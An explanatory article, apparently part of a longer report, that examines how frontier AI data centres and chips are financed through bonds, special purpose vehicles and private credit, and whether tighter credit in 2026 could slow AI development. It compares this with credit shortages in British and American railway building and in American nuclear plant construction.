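# Can tight credit or financial regulation slow frontier AI development?

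## How is frontier AI paid for, and what happens when credit tightens?

Frontier AI development means training and running the most capable AI models of the day. The companies that do it, called frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They improve their models largely by scaling, which means using more compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips in data centres. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) puts the cost of a single 200-megawatt training campus at about $8.2 billion, with roughly a third spent on the building and its power supply and the rest on chips and other equipment. Announced plans could add as much as 200 gigawatts of data centres in the United States between 2026 and 2032, equivalent to a thousand such campuses, which would cost about $8.2 trillion at the same price per campus.

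Much of this money passes through the hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle) that own or lease most AI data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating and could not support financing on this scale alone, so they rent compute from the hyperscalers and in effect rely on the hyperscalers' credit. The hyperscalers used to pay from earnings but now borrow, or have others borrow for them, so the pace of AI development may depend partly on lenders.

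### Where the money comes from

Through 2024, the hyperscalers covered most of their capital spending, on long-lived assets such as buildings, power supply and chips, with operating cash, which is what their existing business brings in after running costs. Stefan Hepp, in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, puts that spending at about $380 billion in 2025 and expects it to roughly double in 2026. This is consistent with the companies' own October forecasts, which Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up to $720–740 billion for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, without Oracle. The cash these four had left after capital spending fell from $209 billion to $62 billion a year, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was negative at all of them except Microsoft. According to *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a New York Fed post on Liberty Street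 Economics, the largest technology firms first outspent their operating earnings in the third quarter of 2025. The two accounts differ somewhat, perhaps because they count different firms, but both show spending outgrowing what the companies' operations bring in.

Hyperscalers put most of their own cash into chips and servers, while outside lenders mostly pay for buildings and power. This split suits lenders because a building can stay useful for decades, compared with perhaps four to six years for a chip.

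Corporate bonds are the simplest kind of borrowing. A bond is a loan divided into tradable pieces. Hyperscalers' bonds are unsecured, which means the buyer has a claim on the company as a whole rather than on a particular building. The company can spend the money on anything. Hyperscalers issued about $120 billion in bonds in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. In the first half of 2026, they issued more than in all of 2025.

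Companies can also raise cash for any purpose by selling new shares. They pay no interest on this money and never have to repay it, but the buyers get part of the future profit and usually some votes. Meta is planning a class of non-voting stock, which would raise money and leave Mark Zuckerberg in control, The Straits Times reported in *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

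A special purpose vehicle is a separate legal entity that borrows for one project, which keeps the debt off the sponsor's balance sheet. The vehicle owns the data centre and the hyperscaler rents it. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026), hyperscalers use such structures to protect their debt ratios and credit ratings. Van Nieuwerburgh gives more weight to share prices, arguing that investors value these firms as fast-growing software companies and that large, visible holdings of buildings and debt would threaten that valuation. He cites an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that hyperscalers have about $970 billion in lease commitments, of which $660 billion is not on their balance sheets.

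Private credit means loans made by investment funds and insurers outside banks and public bond markets. It overlaps with the vehicles, because private credit funds often lend to them. *An Introduction to US Data Center Financing Structures for AI Infrastructure Development*, from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, lists speed, confidentiality and a tolerance for construction risk among private credit's attractions.

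Construction loans, traditionally made by banks, pay for land, labour, materials and fees while a data centre is being built. Skadden's *Hyperscaler Data Centers* (2025) says they usually last three to five years and that lenders judge them partly on the future tenant's creditworthiness. Once the building is full and earning rent, the owner normally replaces the construction loan with longer-term debt, so the arrangement depends on someone being willing to lend again at that point.

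Chip-backed loans are the newest kind. The typical borrower is a neocloud, a smaller company that borrows to buy AI chips and rents them out. If it stops paying, the lender takes and sells the chips, though nobody yet knows what a large stock of used AI chips would fetch. The law firm Quinn Emanuel uses a $7.5 billion loan to the neocloud CoreWeave as its example of such a loan. Frontier developers have begun to use similar financing. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a vehicle to borrow $35 billion, buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which makes the chips, promised to cover the shortfall if Anthropic stopped paying and the chips sold for less than the debt.

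Hepp's estimates of the debt outstanding in each channel, from Chicago Booth, run as follows.

| Channel | What it mostly pays for | What the lender can claim | Outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler bonds | Anything | The company's general ability to pay | $520 billion |
| Project and data-centre finance, including construction loans | Particular sites | The site and its rent | $250 billion |
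| Private credit | Sites, equipment, whole projects | Varies by deal | $200 billion |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | Infrastructure and other income-earning assets | Their income | $60 billion |
| Chip-backed loans to compute providers | Chips | The chips and customer contracts | $35 billion |

These add up to a little over $1 trillion, about half of it in ordinary bonds. The private credit figure is the least certain, because few of these loans are public and it is Hepp's own estimate.

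Forecasts of how AI is funded quickly become outdated. In August 2025, Morgan Stanley expected hyperscalers to need $2.9 trillion for compute over 2025–28, with 48% coming from their own cash flow and the rest from outside, including $800 billion of private credit and $200 billion of corporate debt. Hyperscalers exceeded the corporate debt forecast in the first eighteen months, selling more than $200 billion of bonds. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, also predicted a general shift from operating cash to debt, and a rapidly growing role for private credit.

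### One deal: Meta's Hyperion campus

Meta began building Hyperion, a two-gigawatt campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, in December 2024 as its sole owner. Ten months later it turned the campus into a joint venture. Meta (2025) announced that funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm, would own 80% and Meta 20%, and that the two sides would share development costs of about $27 billion. That sum covers buildings, power, cooling and network connections, but not chips.

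A special purpose vehicle named Beignet sold $27.3 billion of bonds to fund a project worth about $30.4 billion, so the project is 90% debt-funded. On the comparable book measure, Meta itself was 25% debt-funded at the time. The bonds pay 6.58% and mature in 2049. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Data Centers*, a set of talk slides, that this rate is 1.2 percentage points more than Meta pays on its own bonds, which adds $5.7 billion in interest over the life of the deal. Meta pays the extra interest through its rent in exchange for keeping the debt off its books.

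The rent starts in 2029, when the campus should open, and it has to cover interest and repayments on the bonds. Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, cites a later version of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper that puts the margin at $1.12 of cash for every $1 due. A fall of about 11% in the cash would use up the cushion. Schmedders calls this "wafer-thin", which is true by the standards of an ordinary business, but such a margin is not unusual for a single-tenant data centre. The rating agency KBRA gave an investment-grade rating to a $14 billion bond for a Michigan site with average cover of $1.14 for every $1 due. Lenders accept such margins because the cash comes from one contract with one large company, and rent under a fixed lease doesn't fall by a tenth in a bad year unless the tenant leaves or fails.

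Each lease runs for four years, after which Meta can leave or renew, up to a total of 20 years. In its quarterly filing for early 2026, Meta valued the first round of leases at $12.31 billion. That is less than half of the $27 billion the financing vehicle borrowed, even before interest, so no lender would have put up that much on the strength of those leases alone.

A residual value guarantee closes the gap. If Meta ends a lease or declines to renew it, the property goes up for sale, and Meta, subject to certain conditions, makes up the difference between the price and a guaranteed minimum:

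payment = max(0, guaranteed minimum − sale value)

The minimum starts at about $28 billion for the whole campus and then declines. The guarantee lasts for the first 16 years of operation, long enough to reach the last of the four renewal dates.

An example with invented numbers shows the order of losses. Suppose Meta walks away when the guaranteed minimum is $20 billion and the vehicle still owes bondholders $19 billion. If the campus sells for $25 billion, Meta owes nothing, the bondholders get their $19 billion and the owners keep $6 billion. If it sells for only $12 billion, Meta pays $8 billion, the bondholders still get their $19 billion and the owners keep $1 billion. The bondholders lose money only if Meta cannot pay or if a condition of the guarantee fails. With a $12 billion sale, they would then recover about 63 cents on the dollar. A slump in demand for AI could both lower the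 sale price and weaken Meta, so the two would probably happen together. Hepp raises the same worry about Broadcom's promise to Anthropic's lenders.

So whoever buys a Hyperion bond is indirectly lending to Meta. Clifford Chance (2026), a law firm that advised on the deal, describes the bond as tracking the tenant's own credit. The rating agency S&P applied the same logic. After S&P lowered Meta's outlook to negative, Schmedders reports, Beignet's outlook became negative too, as did that of the vehicle behind a similar Meta campus in El Paso, Texas, which BlackRock's funds own jointly with Meta.

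Meta's accounts show much less of this. The company records no liability for the guarantee because it judges that a payment is not probable, although the same filing puts its maximum possible loss on the venture at $45.99 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh objects that Meta must either renew the leases and owe more rent or leave and face the guarantee. He argues that one of these obligations is therefore certain, yet neither is on the balance sheet. This slightly overstates the problem, since Meta would owe nothing under the guarantee if the campus sold for a high enough price. His broader complaint, that reported debt understates Meta's commitments, is hard to dispute. S&P nonetheless left the deal out of Meta's debt and, according to the trade publication IFR, valued the guarantee at zero in that calculation.

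### What "credit tightens" means

Credit tightens when borrowing becomes more expensive or more difficult. The most visible cause is a rise in the policy rate, the short-term interest rate that a central bank sets. A higher policy rate tends to raise costs for all borrowers, not just AI companies. It doesn't change the interest rate on existing fixed-rate debt, so Beignet will pay 6.58% regardless of what the Federal Reserve does.

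The credit spread is the extra interest a borrower pays above the rate on government debt of the same maturity. It widens when lenders think default is more likely, and also when they already hold a lot of similar debt, so spreads can rise for AI borrowers while rates elsewhere do not change. Soon after its sale, the Hyperion bond rose in price from $100 to $110, which cut the yield to a new buyer from 6.58% to 5.68%. Meta's rent did not change, but the owner of the next campus could hope to borrow at a rate closer to 5.68%. When bond prices fall, yields rise and new borrowing costs more. On a deal of this size, one extra percentage point costs $273 million in the first full year.

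Lenders can tighten terms without raising the interest rate. They may want a shorter loan, a guarantee from a stronger company, or stricter covenants, which are promises in the loan agreement that, if broken, give the lender rights such as demanding repayment. They may also want the project to have more cash relative to the debt payments due. Suppose Hyperion's lenders had insisted on $1.30 of cash for every $1 due, instead of $1.12. At the same rent, interest rate and repayment schedule, the project could have carried only about $23.5 billion of debt (27.3 × 1.12 ÷ 1.30). The owners would have had to put in $6.9 billion of their own money, more than twice the $3.1 billion they needed.

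The most extreme form of tight credit is credit rationing, when lenders refuse to lend more at any rate the borrower offers. One reason they refuse is that a very high rate drives away careful borrowers and attracts those who don't much expect to repay. Another is that many funds limit how much they will hold from a single issuer. A fund that has reached its limit on Meta cannot buy another Meta bond, whatever the yield. Goldman Sachs, in a forecast quoted by Cleary Gottlieb, expects such limits to become "somewhat more binding in coming years".

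Higher interest rates and a shortage of credit therefore affect a building project differently. Higher rates reduce the expected profit, and a company that expects large profits from AI may accept them. A shortage of credit can stop a project that would have been profitable at almost any rate. Borrowers with a repayment deadline are the most exposed. A data-centre owner whose construction loan matures in March needs a new lender by then, even if the tenant has paid every month's rent. Chicago Booth's Hepp expects a sell-off in AI shares to show up first as wider spreads for strong companies, and to hurt project borrowers through breached covenants and failed refinancings. All of this can happen without a default. Some lenders had already begun to reduce their exposure in 2026. By late October the bond manager Pimco had sold roughly half of the Hyperion debt it had bought, which totalled about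 $18 billion.

### Two separate questions

A finance-driven slowdown is an unintended fall in the pace of AI development caused by more expensive or scarcer funding. Lenders who cause one are worried about repayment and need not be thinking about the safety of AI models. Whether tight credit can have this effect depends on whether money is what limits construction. In September 2026, Cleary Gottlieb still named electricity supply as the main constraint, ahead of capital. Such a slowdown might not make AI safer, because developers would choose for themselves what to cut.

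A financial lever is a financial rule or lending condition meant to change how fast or how safely AI is developed. A bank regulator could make banks fund a larger share of their AI loans with their owners' money. A securities regulator could require companies to disclose guarantees like Meta's more fully, and a lender could write a safety condition into a loan agreement. These measures raise questions that an accidental credit squeeze does not, such as who has the authority to act, which developers would be affected, and how easily they could switch to lenders the measures don't cover.

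Tight credit and financial regulation both differ from a pause, which is an agreed or legally required halt to training more capable models, with stated conditions for resuming. Tight credit makes it harder for developers to finance buildings and chips they have yet to pay for, but they can still train whatever they like on the ones they already have. It also has no stated conditions for resuming, and ends when lenders are willing to lend again.

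## Can tight credit by itself slow or stop frontier AI?

Tight credit can slow AI development by making borrowing more expensive (the price channel) or by leading lenders to refuse to lend more at any interest rate (the rationing channel). In autumn 2026, lenders both charged AI borrowers more and turned some away. But the largest companies kept building, and there is no public sign that any frontier developer cancelled a training run for lack of money.

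### What a higher interest rate costs

Suppose a one-gigawatt campus costs $45 billion and its owners borrow 70% of that. If the interest rate rises from 5% to 7%:

extra interest = $45 billion × 0.70 × (0.07 − 0.05) = $0.63 billion a year

If the campus's users pay $12.5 billion a year for its compute, the extra interest adds about 5% to their bill.

The $45 billion is close to Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate, which works out at $41 billion per gigawatt. The 70% is an assumption. At the 90% that Meta's Hyperion vehicle borrowed, the extra interest would be $0.81 billion. The two rates come from Carolyn Campbell of Morgan Stanley, who said in October that yields on the highest-rated data-centre bonds had risen from less than 5% at the start of the year to almost 7%, according to 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. The $12.5 billion is also an assumption,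 and nearly half of it would go on replacing the chips if they make up two-thirds of the campus's cost and last five years.

The owners could also absorb the extra interest themselves. The table shows both possibilities, assuming the campus earns 12% a year on its full cost before interest.

| Interest rate | Yearly interest | Rise in the users' bill, if they pay the increase | Owners' yearly return, if they absorb it |
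|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.58 billion | none | 28% |
| 7% | $2.21 billion | 5% | 24% |
| 11% | $3.47 billion | 15% | 14% |

Few owners would abandon a campus because their return fell from 28% to 24%. At an 11% return, they earn only three percentage points more than their lenders, even though they lose money first if the project fails. Some projects had come close to that point by the autumn, according to 董's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. A developer that needs a 12% return has little reason to build if financing costs almost 12%.

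For everyone else, a 5% rise in cost is small compared with the industry's growth. Hepp expected hyperscalers' capital spending to roughly double in 2026. If it doubled every year and each dollar bought 5% less, construction would run about four weeks behind.

### Why a refusal does more damage

Suppose lenders will fund only half of the same campus, instead of 70%. With $13.5 billion of their own, the owners can build a campus costing $27 billion, which is 0.6 gigawatts instead of one. If every builder met the same condition, the industry would fall about nine months behind, on the same assumption of yearly doubling. The owners could sell shares or find a partner to raise the missing money, but offering a higher interest rate would not help.

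It wouldn't help because lenders are at or near their limits. A bank that makes a large construction loan usually keeps part of it and sells the rest, or pays an insurer to take some of the risk, so that it can lend again. According to 金融界, a manager at a large European bank told reporters that his bank was close to its limit on data centres and that selling loans or passing on their risk could take five months. Some insurers that usually take such risks had said months earlier that they were at or near their own limits.

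Guarantees don't solve this problem. When Google guarantees a neocloud's debt, the lender swaps the risk that the neocloud fails for the risk that Google does. A lender that already holds a lot of Google's debt therefore gains little room to lend more. Tucker Roberts, an analyst at the trading firm Citadel Securities, expects a shortage of buyers willing to hold yet more risk on the same few guarantors. Citadel Securities was not predicting a credit crunch, and technology companies raised tens of billions of dollars that same week.

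Refusals can also spread because investors wait for each other. John Yovanovic of MetLife Investment Management pointed out that a new AI bond might soon trade below its issue price even if it paid well over its full life. An investor who expects that is better off buying later, and if enough investors wait, the borrower cannot sell the bond.

### Autumn 2026

Lenders were eager to fund AI in early 2026. Companies had issued almost $236 billion of AI-related debt by the end of May, four times as much as a year earlier, and Morgan Stanley expected nearly $570 billion for the whole year, according to Reuters' *Global AI debt issuance to top $500 billion in 2026* (2026). Companies issued another $113 billion in June.

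Over the summer, weaker borrowers had to offer investors better terms. Three of the ten high-yield data-centre bonds (bonds from companies with low credit ratings) issued in the year before July sold at a discount, but the next four all did, 董 reports from Morgan Stanley's data. CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner that was developing a data centre for Meta, got 98.5 cents for each dollar of a $2.3 billion bond and had to pay 7.875% interest. Investors used to consider a tenant like Meta enough reassurance.

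The Federal Reserve raised its policy rate by a quarter of a point on 16 September, to 3.75–4%. Roytburg's (2026) *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up* reports that the yield on ten-year US government debt, which matters more for long-term loans, had just reached 5%. AI borrowers also faced wider spreads than others. KSL's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* describes investors as cautious about AI bonds but bidding eagerly for those of banks and industrial firms. A general shortage of money would have hurt banks and industrial firms too.

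AI-related debt issuance then fell to $23 billion in September, four-fifths below June, according to Financial Times figures cited in Mills's *Banks are pulling back* (2026). Comparing September with June overstates the decline, because June was exceptional and issuance had averaged about $47 billion a month from January to May. The drop also seems not to have lasted. By early November, Morgan Stanley had counted $646 billion for the year, according to 金融界's *10月仅50亿美元！AI杠杆融资突然遇冷* (2026). If the two sets of figures cover similar deals, issuance in July, August and October averaged around $90 billion a month.

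That calculation is rough because there is no agreed definition of AI debt. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives one estimate of $599 billion and a Federal Reserve measure of more than $680 billion. The gap is over three times September's total. Still, these counts all exceed the $570 billion that Morgan Stanley forecast in June, before credit tightened.

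In October the trouble centred on neoclouds. CoreWeave's shares and bonds fell sharply, and one of its bonds yielded more than 15%. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, confirmed that his bank was tightening credit. Firmus, another neocloud, shelved a share sale that would have valued it at more than $30 billion. A third, Volta, raised $5 billion, but its bankers had to increase the loan's discount and interest rate until it yielded more than 11%. 金融界 counted at least 18 data-centre financings with double-digit yields by the end of the month.

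Pimco sold about half of its Hyperion bonds after the project had received its cash, so the sale didn't reduce the project's funding. But such sales can make borrowing more expensive for the next project.

The clearest evidence of rationing came in November. Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) reported that some banks that had been lining up to fund AI deals a few weeks earlier now said they were reluctant to do more, even with guarantees from companies such as Google and Anthropic. Nasdaq 100 shares had lost $2.5 trillion in value in one day the week before, and the midterm elections had raised the prospect of tighter oversight of data centres. Chris Poggi, a finance lawyer at Ropes & Gray, said that debt investors' "books have become full" and that these investors were asking whether they had lent as much as they would this year.

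The report relies on unnamed bankers, who described a change of only a few days and said lenders were reluctant, not that they were refusing. Poggi also said "this year," so lenders may have room to lend again in January. But fear of default alone doesn't easily explain why lenders would hesitate even with Google's guarantee. Their reluctance fits Roberts's earlier warning that lenders already held too much debt that depended on the same few companies.

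### What kept going

Only the riskier part of the debt market nearly closed. In October, companies with low credit ratings issued $5 billion of AI-related debt, all of it Volta's loan, and Morgan Stanley expected little more that year. Hyperscalers could still sell bonds. By the end of November, Amazon had sold about $63 billion of bonds in 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent) $45 billion, and Meta and Oracle $25 billion each, according to 中财网's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建 信用市场风险与机遇并存* (2026).

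Hyperscalers paid more for this money, but the extra cost was small for companies of their size. The average yield on highly rated technology companies' bonds had risen by about 1.4 percentage points in a year, to around 6%. An increase of that size adds about $1.9 billion a year to the interest on the $133 billion of bonds that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta sold. Those three companies and Microsoft planned capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026. Morgan Stanley left its forecast of hyperscalers' 2027 spending unchanged after the elections.

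董 reports that no major deal had yet had to be withdrawn in early autumn. Connor Minnaar, a bond manager at Manulife, said that many developers were racing to bring capacity online and treated the cost of finance as secondary. Some borrowers later gave up on particular deals. The neocloud Nebius dropped a planned bond in October, but arranged a $3.5 billion loan from Citigroup the same month, partly to buy chips. A company that loses one kind of lender may still find another, so a dropped bond is weak evidence that the company has stopped building.

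Tight credit could still affect frontier developers through the weaker companies that build for them. SB Energy, which is majority-owned by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, has contracts worth $430 billion in future revenue, most of it from OpenAI. It needs $174 billion to fulfil them, has never completed a data centre, and has put its share sale on hold, according to a Financial Times report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. If SB Energy cannot raise the money, OpenAI will have to find that compute elsewhere or do without it. Most of these projects have not been built yet, so a failure to fund them would not yet show in OpenAI's models.

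Hyperscalers are also becoming more dependent on lenders. The forecast that 中财网 cites puts their free cash flow (operating cash left after capital spending) at a low of minus $200 billion in 2027. Goldman Sachs expects them to issue $420 billion of debt that year, up from $250 billion in 2026. The same reluctance among lenders would therefore matter more in 2027 than it did in autumn 2026. Brill (2026), a bond manager at the investment firm Invesco, argues in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* that credit may determine how fast AI advances. This is more plausible for the years ahead than for 2026.

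### Power supply and local opposition

Many data centres ran late in 2026 for reasons that had little to do with credit. The data firm RegLayer counted at least 47 large projects that were delayed, were withdrawn or failed to get permission during the year. More than 1,000 American communities tried to introduce moratoria or other restrictions, and some regulators refused grid connections to projects that did not bring their own power. Microsoft pulled out as the main tenant of a British data centre planned by the neocloud Nscale, at a site where the grid is not expected to deliver power until the 2030s. None of these cases, which Parekh collects from several newspapers, is evidence that cheaper loans would have got a project built.

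The causes are hard to separate, because a delay in power supply can turn into a credit problem. In September, Oracle told the developer of its New Mexico campus that it could postpone payments because the late power was beyond its control. Lenders had put $18 billion into the project. People familiar with the loan told The Information that Oracle would owe rent even if the power never arrived, but the dispute made lenders examine every similar contract more closely. One hedge fund turned down a deal after finding that a party could leave if the project ran more than three months late. In another deal, the compute customer could leave after 180 days.

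Power shortages and local opposition can make lenders withdraw, so a project that loses its lender may have had a grid or permit problem first. The best evidence that credit can hold up a project by itself would be a site that had power, permits and a committed tenant but stood empty because nobody would fund it. The reporting from autumn 2026 contains no clear example. It does describe lenders at their limits and borrowers paying 11%, so credit was probably delaying some sites that had no other problem, though the number is unknown.

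### Does AI investment respond to interest rates?

Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh thinks tight credit does affect AI investment. At a press conference on 28 October, after the Fed had left its rate at 3.75–4%, he rejected the idea that investors expect such high returns from AI that borrowing costs hardly matter to them. "Interest rates get in the cracks," he said, and he pointed to wider spreads on some assets as a sign that investors were becoming choosier. Estrada (2026), in *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh's warning to AI investors*, takes this to mean that higher rates may not stop companies from investing in AI, but can affect which projects get money, and how much.

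Hoffman (2026) disagrees in *The AI boom doesn't answer to the Fed*. She argues that the AI giants kept borrowing as rates rose, and that this weakened the Fed's main tool against inflation. The volume of debt in 2026 supports her, as does the worked example, in which two percentage points of extra interest add only 5% to the cost of compute.

Warsh and Hoffman are partly talking about different borrowers. Warsh's point holds for a neocloud that borrows at 11%, and Hoffman's for Amazon. Warsh also claims only that rates have some effect, which could be true even while spending grows quickly, because it might have grown faster without the rate rise. Five days earlier, in *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (2026), Hoffman had argued that fear was growing among AI's lenders. Her two arguments are consistent if AI companies are limited by how much of their debt lenders will hold,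 and the Fed's rate has only a weak effect on that.

AI companies' borrowing may also tighten credit. In September, Warsh said that hyperscalers' borrowing had helped to push up government bond yields, because "the competition for capital is real". Pimco considers this effect overstated and attributes most of the rise to the conflict in Iran and to investors' changed view of Warsh's willingness to raise rates. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) also casts doubt on the effect, because AI bonds compete most directly with government debt when they are almost as safe and so have narrow spreads, but hyperscalers' spreads have been widening. If Warsh is even partly right, AI companies' borrowing raises their own borrowing costs, which slows a debt-financed boom a little as it grows.

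Warsh did not present any of this as a way to make AI safer. When a reporter asked him about AI safety in September, he said those decisions belonged to other parts of the government.

### From less building to slower progress

Refusing a loan today may not reduce the supply of compute for years. Hyperion will take at least four years to build. If other large campuses take about as long, a refusal in November 2026 to fund a new one would start to reduce supply around the end of the decade. Refusing a loan for chips for a finished building would have an effect within months. In both cases, developers can keep training models on the chips already installed.

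Developers can also choose how to split a compute shortage between training new models and running existing ones for customers, because both use the same kinds of chips. Suppose a developer expected 100 units of compute next year, half for each purpose, and gets 85. It could leave training untouched and cut its service to customers by 30%, or do the reverse. Cutting service loses revenue when money is hard to borrow, which is a reason to cut training instead. But falling behind rivals also loses customers, so a 15% shortage of compute could reduce training by anywhere from 0% to 30%.

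Better algorithms make up for some of the missing hardware. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's training compute doubles each year and better methods triple what it gets from each chip. Its effective compute then grows sixfold a year. If tight credit cut hardware growth from 100% to 50% a year, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold, or about 2.2 doublings a year instead of 2.6. The true loss could be larger, since researchers need the same chips to test new methods, or smaller, if a shortage pushed them to work harder on efficiency.

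## What happened when earlier technology buildouts ran short of credit?

Companies cut back sharply when credit ran short during earlier technology buildouts. British railway companies cut their investment by 78% in the five years after 1847, American railroads laid 79% less track in 1875 than in 1872, and telecom companies halved their capital spending after 2000. All three industries later recovered at least partly, but American electricity companies stopped ordering nuclear plants in 1978 and did not start again for about thirty years. Lenders contributed to each decline, but builders had also misjudged costs or demand, so some projects would have failed even with easy credit.

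### British railways after 1847

Private investors paid for nearly all of Britain's railways. They bought shares with a small deposit and promised to pay the rest in instalments while the company built the line. Campbell (2013), in *Deriving the railway mania*, treats these part-paid shares as a form of leverage, because a small deposit exposed the buyer to gains and losses on a much larger asset. The arrangement also meant a railway could keep building only if its shareholders could pay the next instalment.

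That became harder in 1847. A failed harvest in England and Ireland led to heavy food imports, which drained gold from the Bank of England. The law tied the Bank's notes to its gold, so the Bank tightened credit. One of the worst financial crises in British history followed, as Liberty Street Economics recounts.

The yearly figures below come from Odlyzko (2010), *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*. Miles opened are the differences between his yearly totals for track in service.

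| Year | Railway investment | Miles opened |
|---|---|---|
| 1845 | £13.1 million | 293 |
| 1846 | £30.0 million | 595 |
| 1847 | £43.9 million | 909 |
| 1848 | £33.1 million | 1,400 |
| 1849 | £24.8 million | 687 |
| 1850 | £13.1 million | 589 |
| 1851 | £9.9 million | 269 |
| 1852 | £9.7 million | 446 |

Odlyzko concludes that Britain's financial crisis of 1847 had little effect on railway investment, which was about 7% of GDP that year. Railways opened more track in the year after the crisis than ever before. Even in 1850, they spent more than in any year before 1845, because a line would earn a little money only if it was finished. The panic itself ended when the government told the Bank of England to exceed its legal limit and lend. Investors abandoned many other railway schemes when they could not pay the instalments, according to the history website Railway Mania. By 1852, companies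 had built about 60% of the nearly 12,000 miles that Parliament approved.

The larger problem was that the new lines were bad investments. Promoters promised that a mile of track would cost about £20,000 and bring in £2,000 a year. It usually cost £30,000–40,000 and brought in £1,000–1,500, according to Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*. Running costs took half of the revenue, instead of the expected 40%. At the middle of those ranges:

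promised return = £2,000 × 0.6 ÷ £20,000 = 6% a year

actual return = £1,250 × 0.5 ÷ £35,000 = 1.8% a year

British government debt paid about 3%. Easier credit would therefore have built more lines that earned less than a government bond.

Odlyzko argues that false accounting hid the railways' poor returns for a while but didn't cause them. In early 1849, shareholders learned that George Hudson, the most powerful man in the railway industry, had falsified accounts and stolen from them. Construction costs stayed high even after investors became more vigilant and brought in professional accountants.

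Railway companies kept the track, and established companies had bought or leased many of the new lines. Campbell and Turner, in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*, see these deals as a strategy to defend the established companies' positions against rivals. Ordinary shareholders bore most of the losses, while bondholders and the owners of the acquired lines usually did well. Investment was still only £10.9 million in 1860. Another boom followed, and in 1865 Parliament authorised railways to raise almost £56 million, according to *Bagehot's bubble failure*.

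### American railroads after 1873

American railroads depended more on bonds. By 1870 they had about 50,000 miles of track and were adding 12% a year. The expansion employed about a tenth of the country's non-farm labour, according to Virginia Tech's *U.S. Railroad Construction, 1860-1880*.

The bank Jay Cooke & Co. was financing the Northern Pacific, a railroad planned to run from Duluth to Seattle. Liberty Street Economics' *Crisis Chronicles* (2016) dates its trouble to at least a year before the crash of 1873. In 1872 the public learned that another railroad, the Union Pacific, had used a shell company called Crédit Mobilier to inflate its costs and collect larger subsidies. Investors lost confidence in railroads, and Congress became less willing to support new ones. Cooke's bank used its depositors' money to fill the funding gap. Depositors then began to withdraw their money, and the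 bank suspended payments on 18 September 1873.

Railroads laid 7,500 miles of track in 1872 and only 1,600 in 1875, according to Legends of America's *Financial Panic of 1873*, a popular history page. About 55 railroads had failed by November 1873, and another 60 went bankrupt within a year of the start of the panic.

Credit did more damage in the United States than in Britain, partly because a railroad with few passengers can cut its dividend but must still pay interest on its bonds. But the Northern Pacific also suffered from mismanagement and construction problems, and according to Virginia Tech, Cooke's failure was as much a symptom of overbuilding as a cause of the depression. Government policy then kept money tight. In 1874 President Grant vetoed a bill to put more money into circulation, and an 1875 law committed the country to return to the gold standard. Liberty Street Economics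 leaves open whether this policy or a lack of good investments made the depression last more than five years.

By 1881, railroads were laying more track per year than they had in 1872. The Northern Pacific went bankrupt in 1875, its bondholders exchanged their bonds for shares, and the company completed the line in 1883.

### American nuclear plants in the 1970s and 1980s

Orders for American reactors collapsed in 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island, according to *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a study for the US Energy Information Administration.

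| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 41 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 14 |
| 1979 | 0 | 8 |
| 1980 | 0 | 16 |
| 1981 | 0 | 6 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 |

By the end of 1982, utilities had cancelled 100 of the 251 reactors they had ever ordered, after spending about $10 billion on them. Cancellations alone understate how much utilities cut back early on, because they had also postponed 70 reactors by September 1974, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost*.

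Most of these utilities were investor-owned. They raised 30% of their capital from outside in 1965 and 53% in 1980, while the yield on a typical new utility bond rose from 4.7% to 13.4%. Covenants on their existing bonds generally required them to earn at least twice the interest they owed. Average earnings fell from 5.5 times interest in 1965 to 2.6 times in 1980, so many companies had little room to borrow more. They could still sell shares, but only at about 70% of book value, which hurt existing shareholders.

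State regulators usually let a utility charge customers for a plant only once it was running. Until then, the utility recorded an allowance for the cost of the money tied up in construction and counted it as profit, although the allowance wasn't cash and couldn't be used to pay bondholders. This allowance made up 4% of investor-owned utilities' profit in 1965 and 41% in 1980.

#### Interest during construction

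A builder that spends the same amount each year, and borrows all of it, owes the following when the plant opens:

debt at opening = yearly spending × ((1 + interest rate)^years − 1) ÷ interest rate

Utilities that started building reactors in 1970–71 expected construction to take about five years, but it took eleven. Suppose a plant costs $1 billion before interest, no matter how long construction takes.

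| Interest rate | Debt after 5 years | Debt after 11 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.11 billion | $1.29 billion |
| 10% | $1.22 billion | $1.68 billion |

At 10%, the delay adds $460 million of interest, while doubling the interest rate on a plant that opens on time adds only about $115 million.

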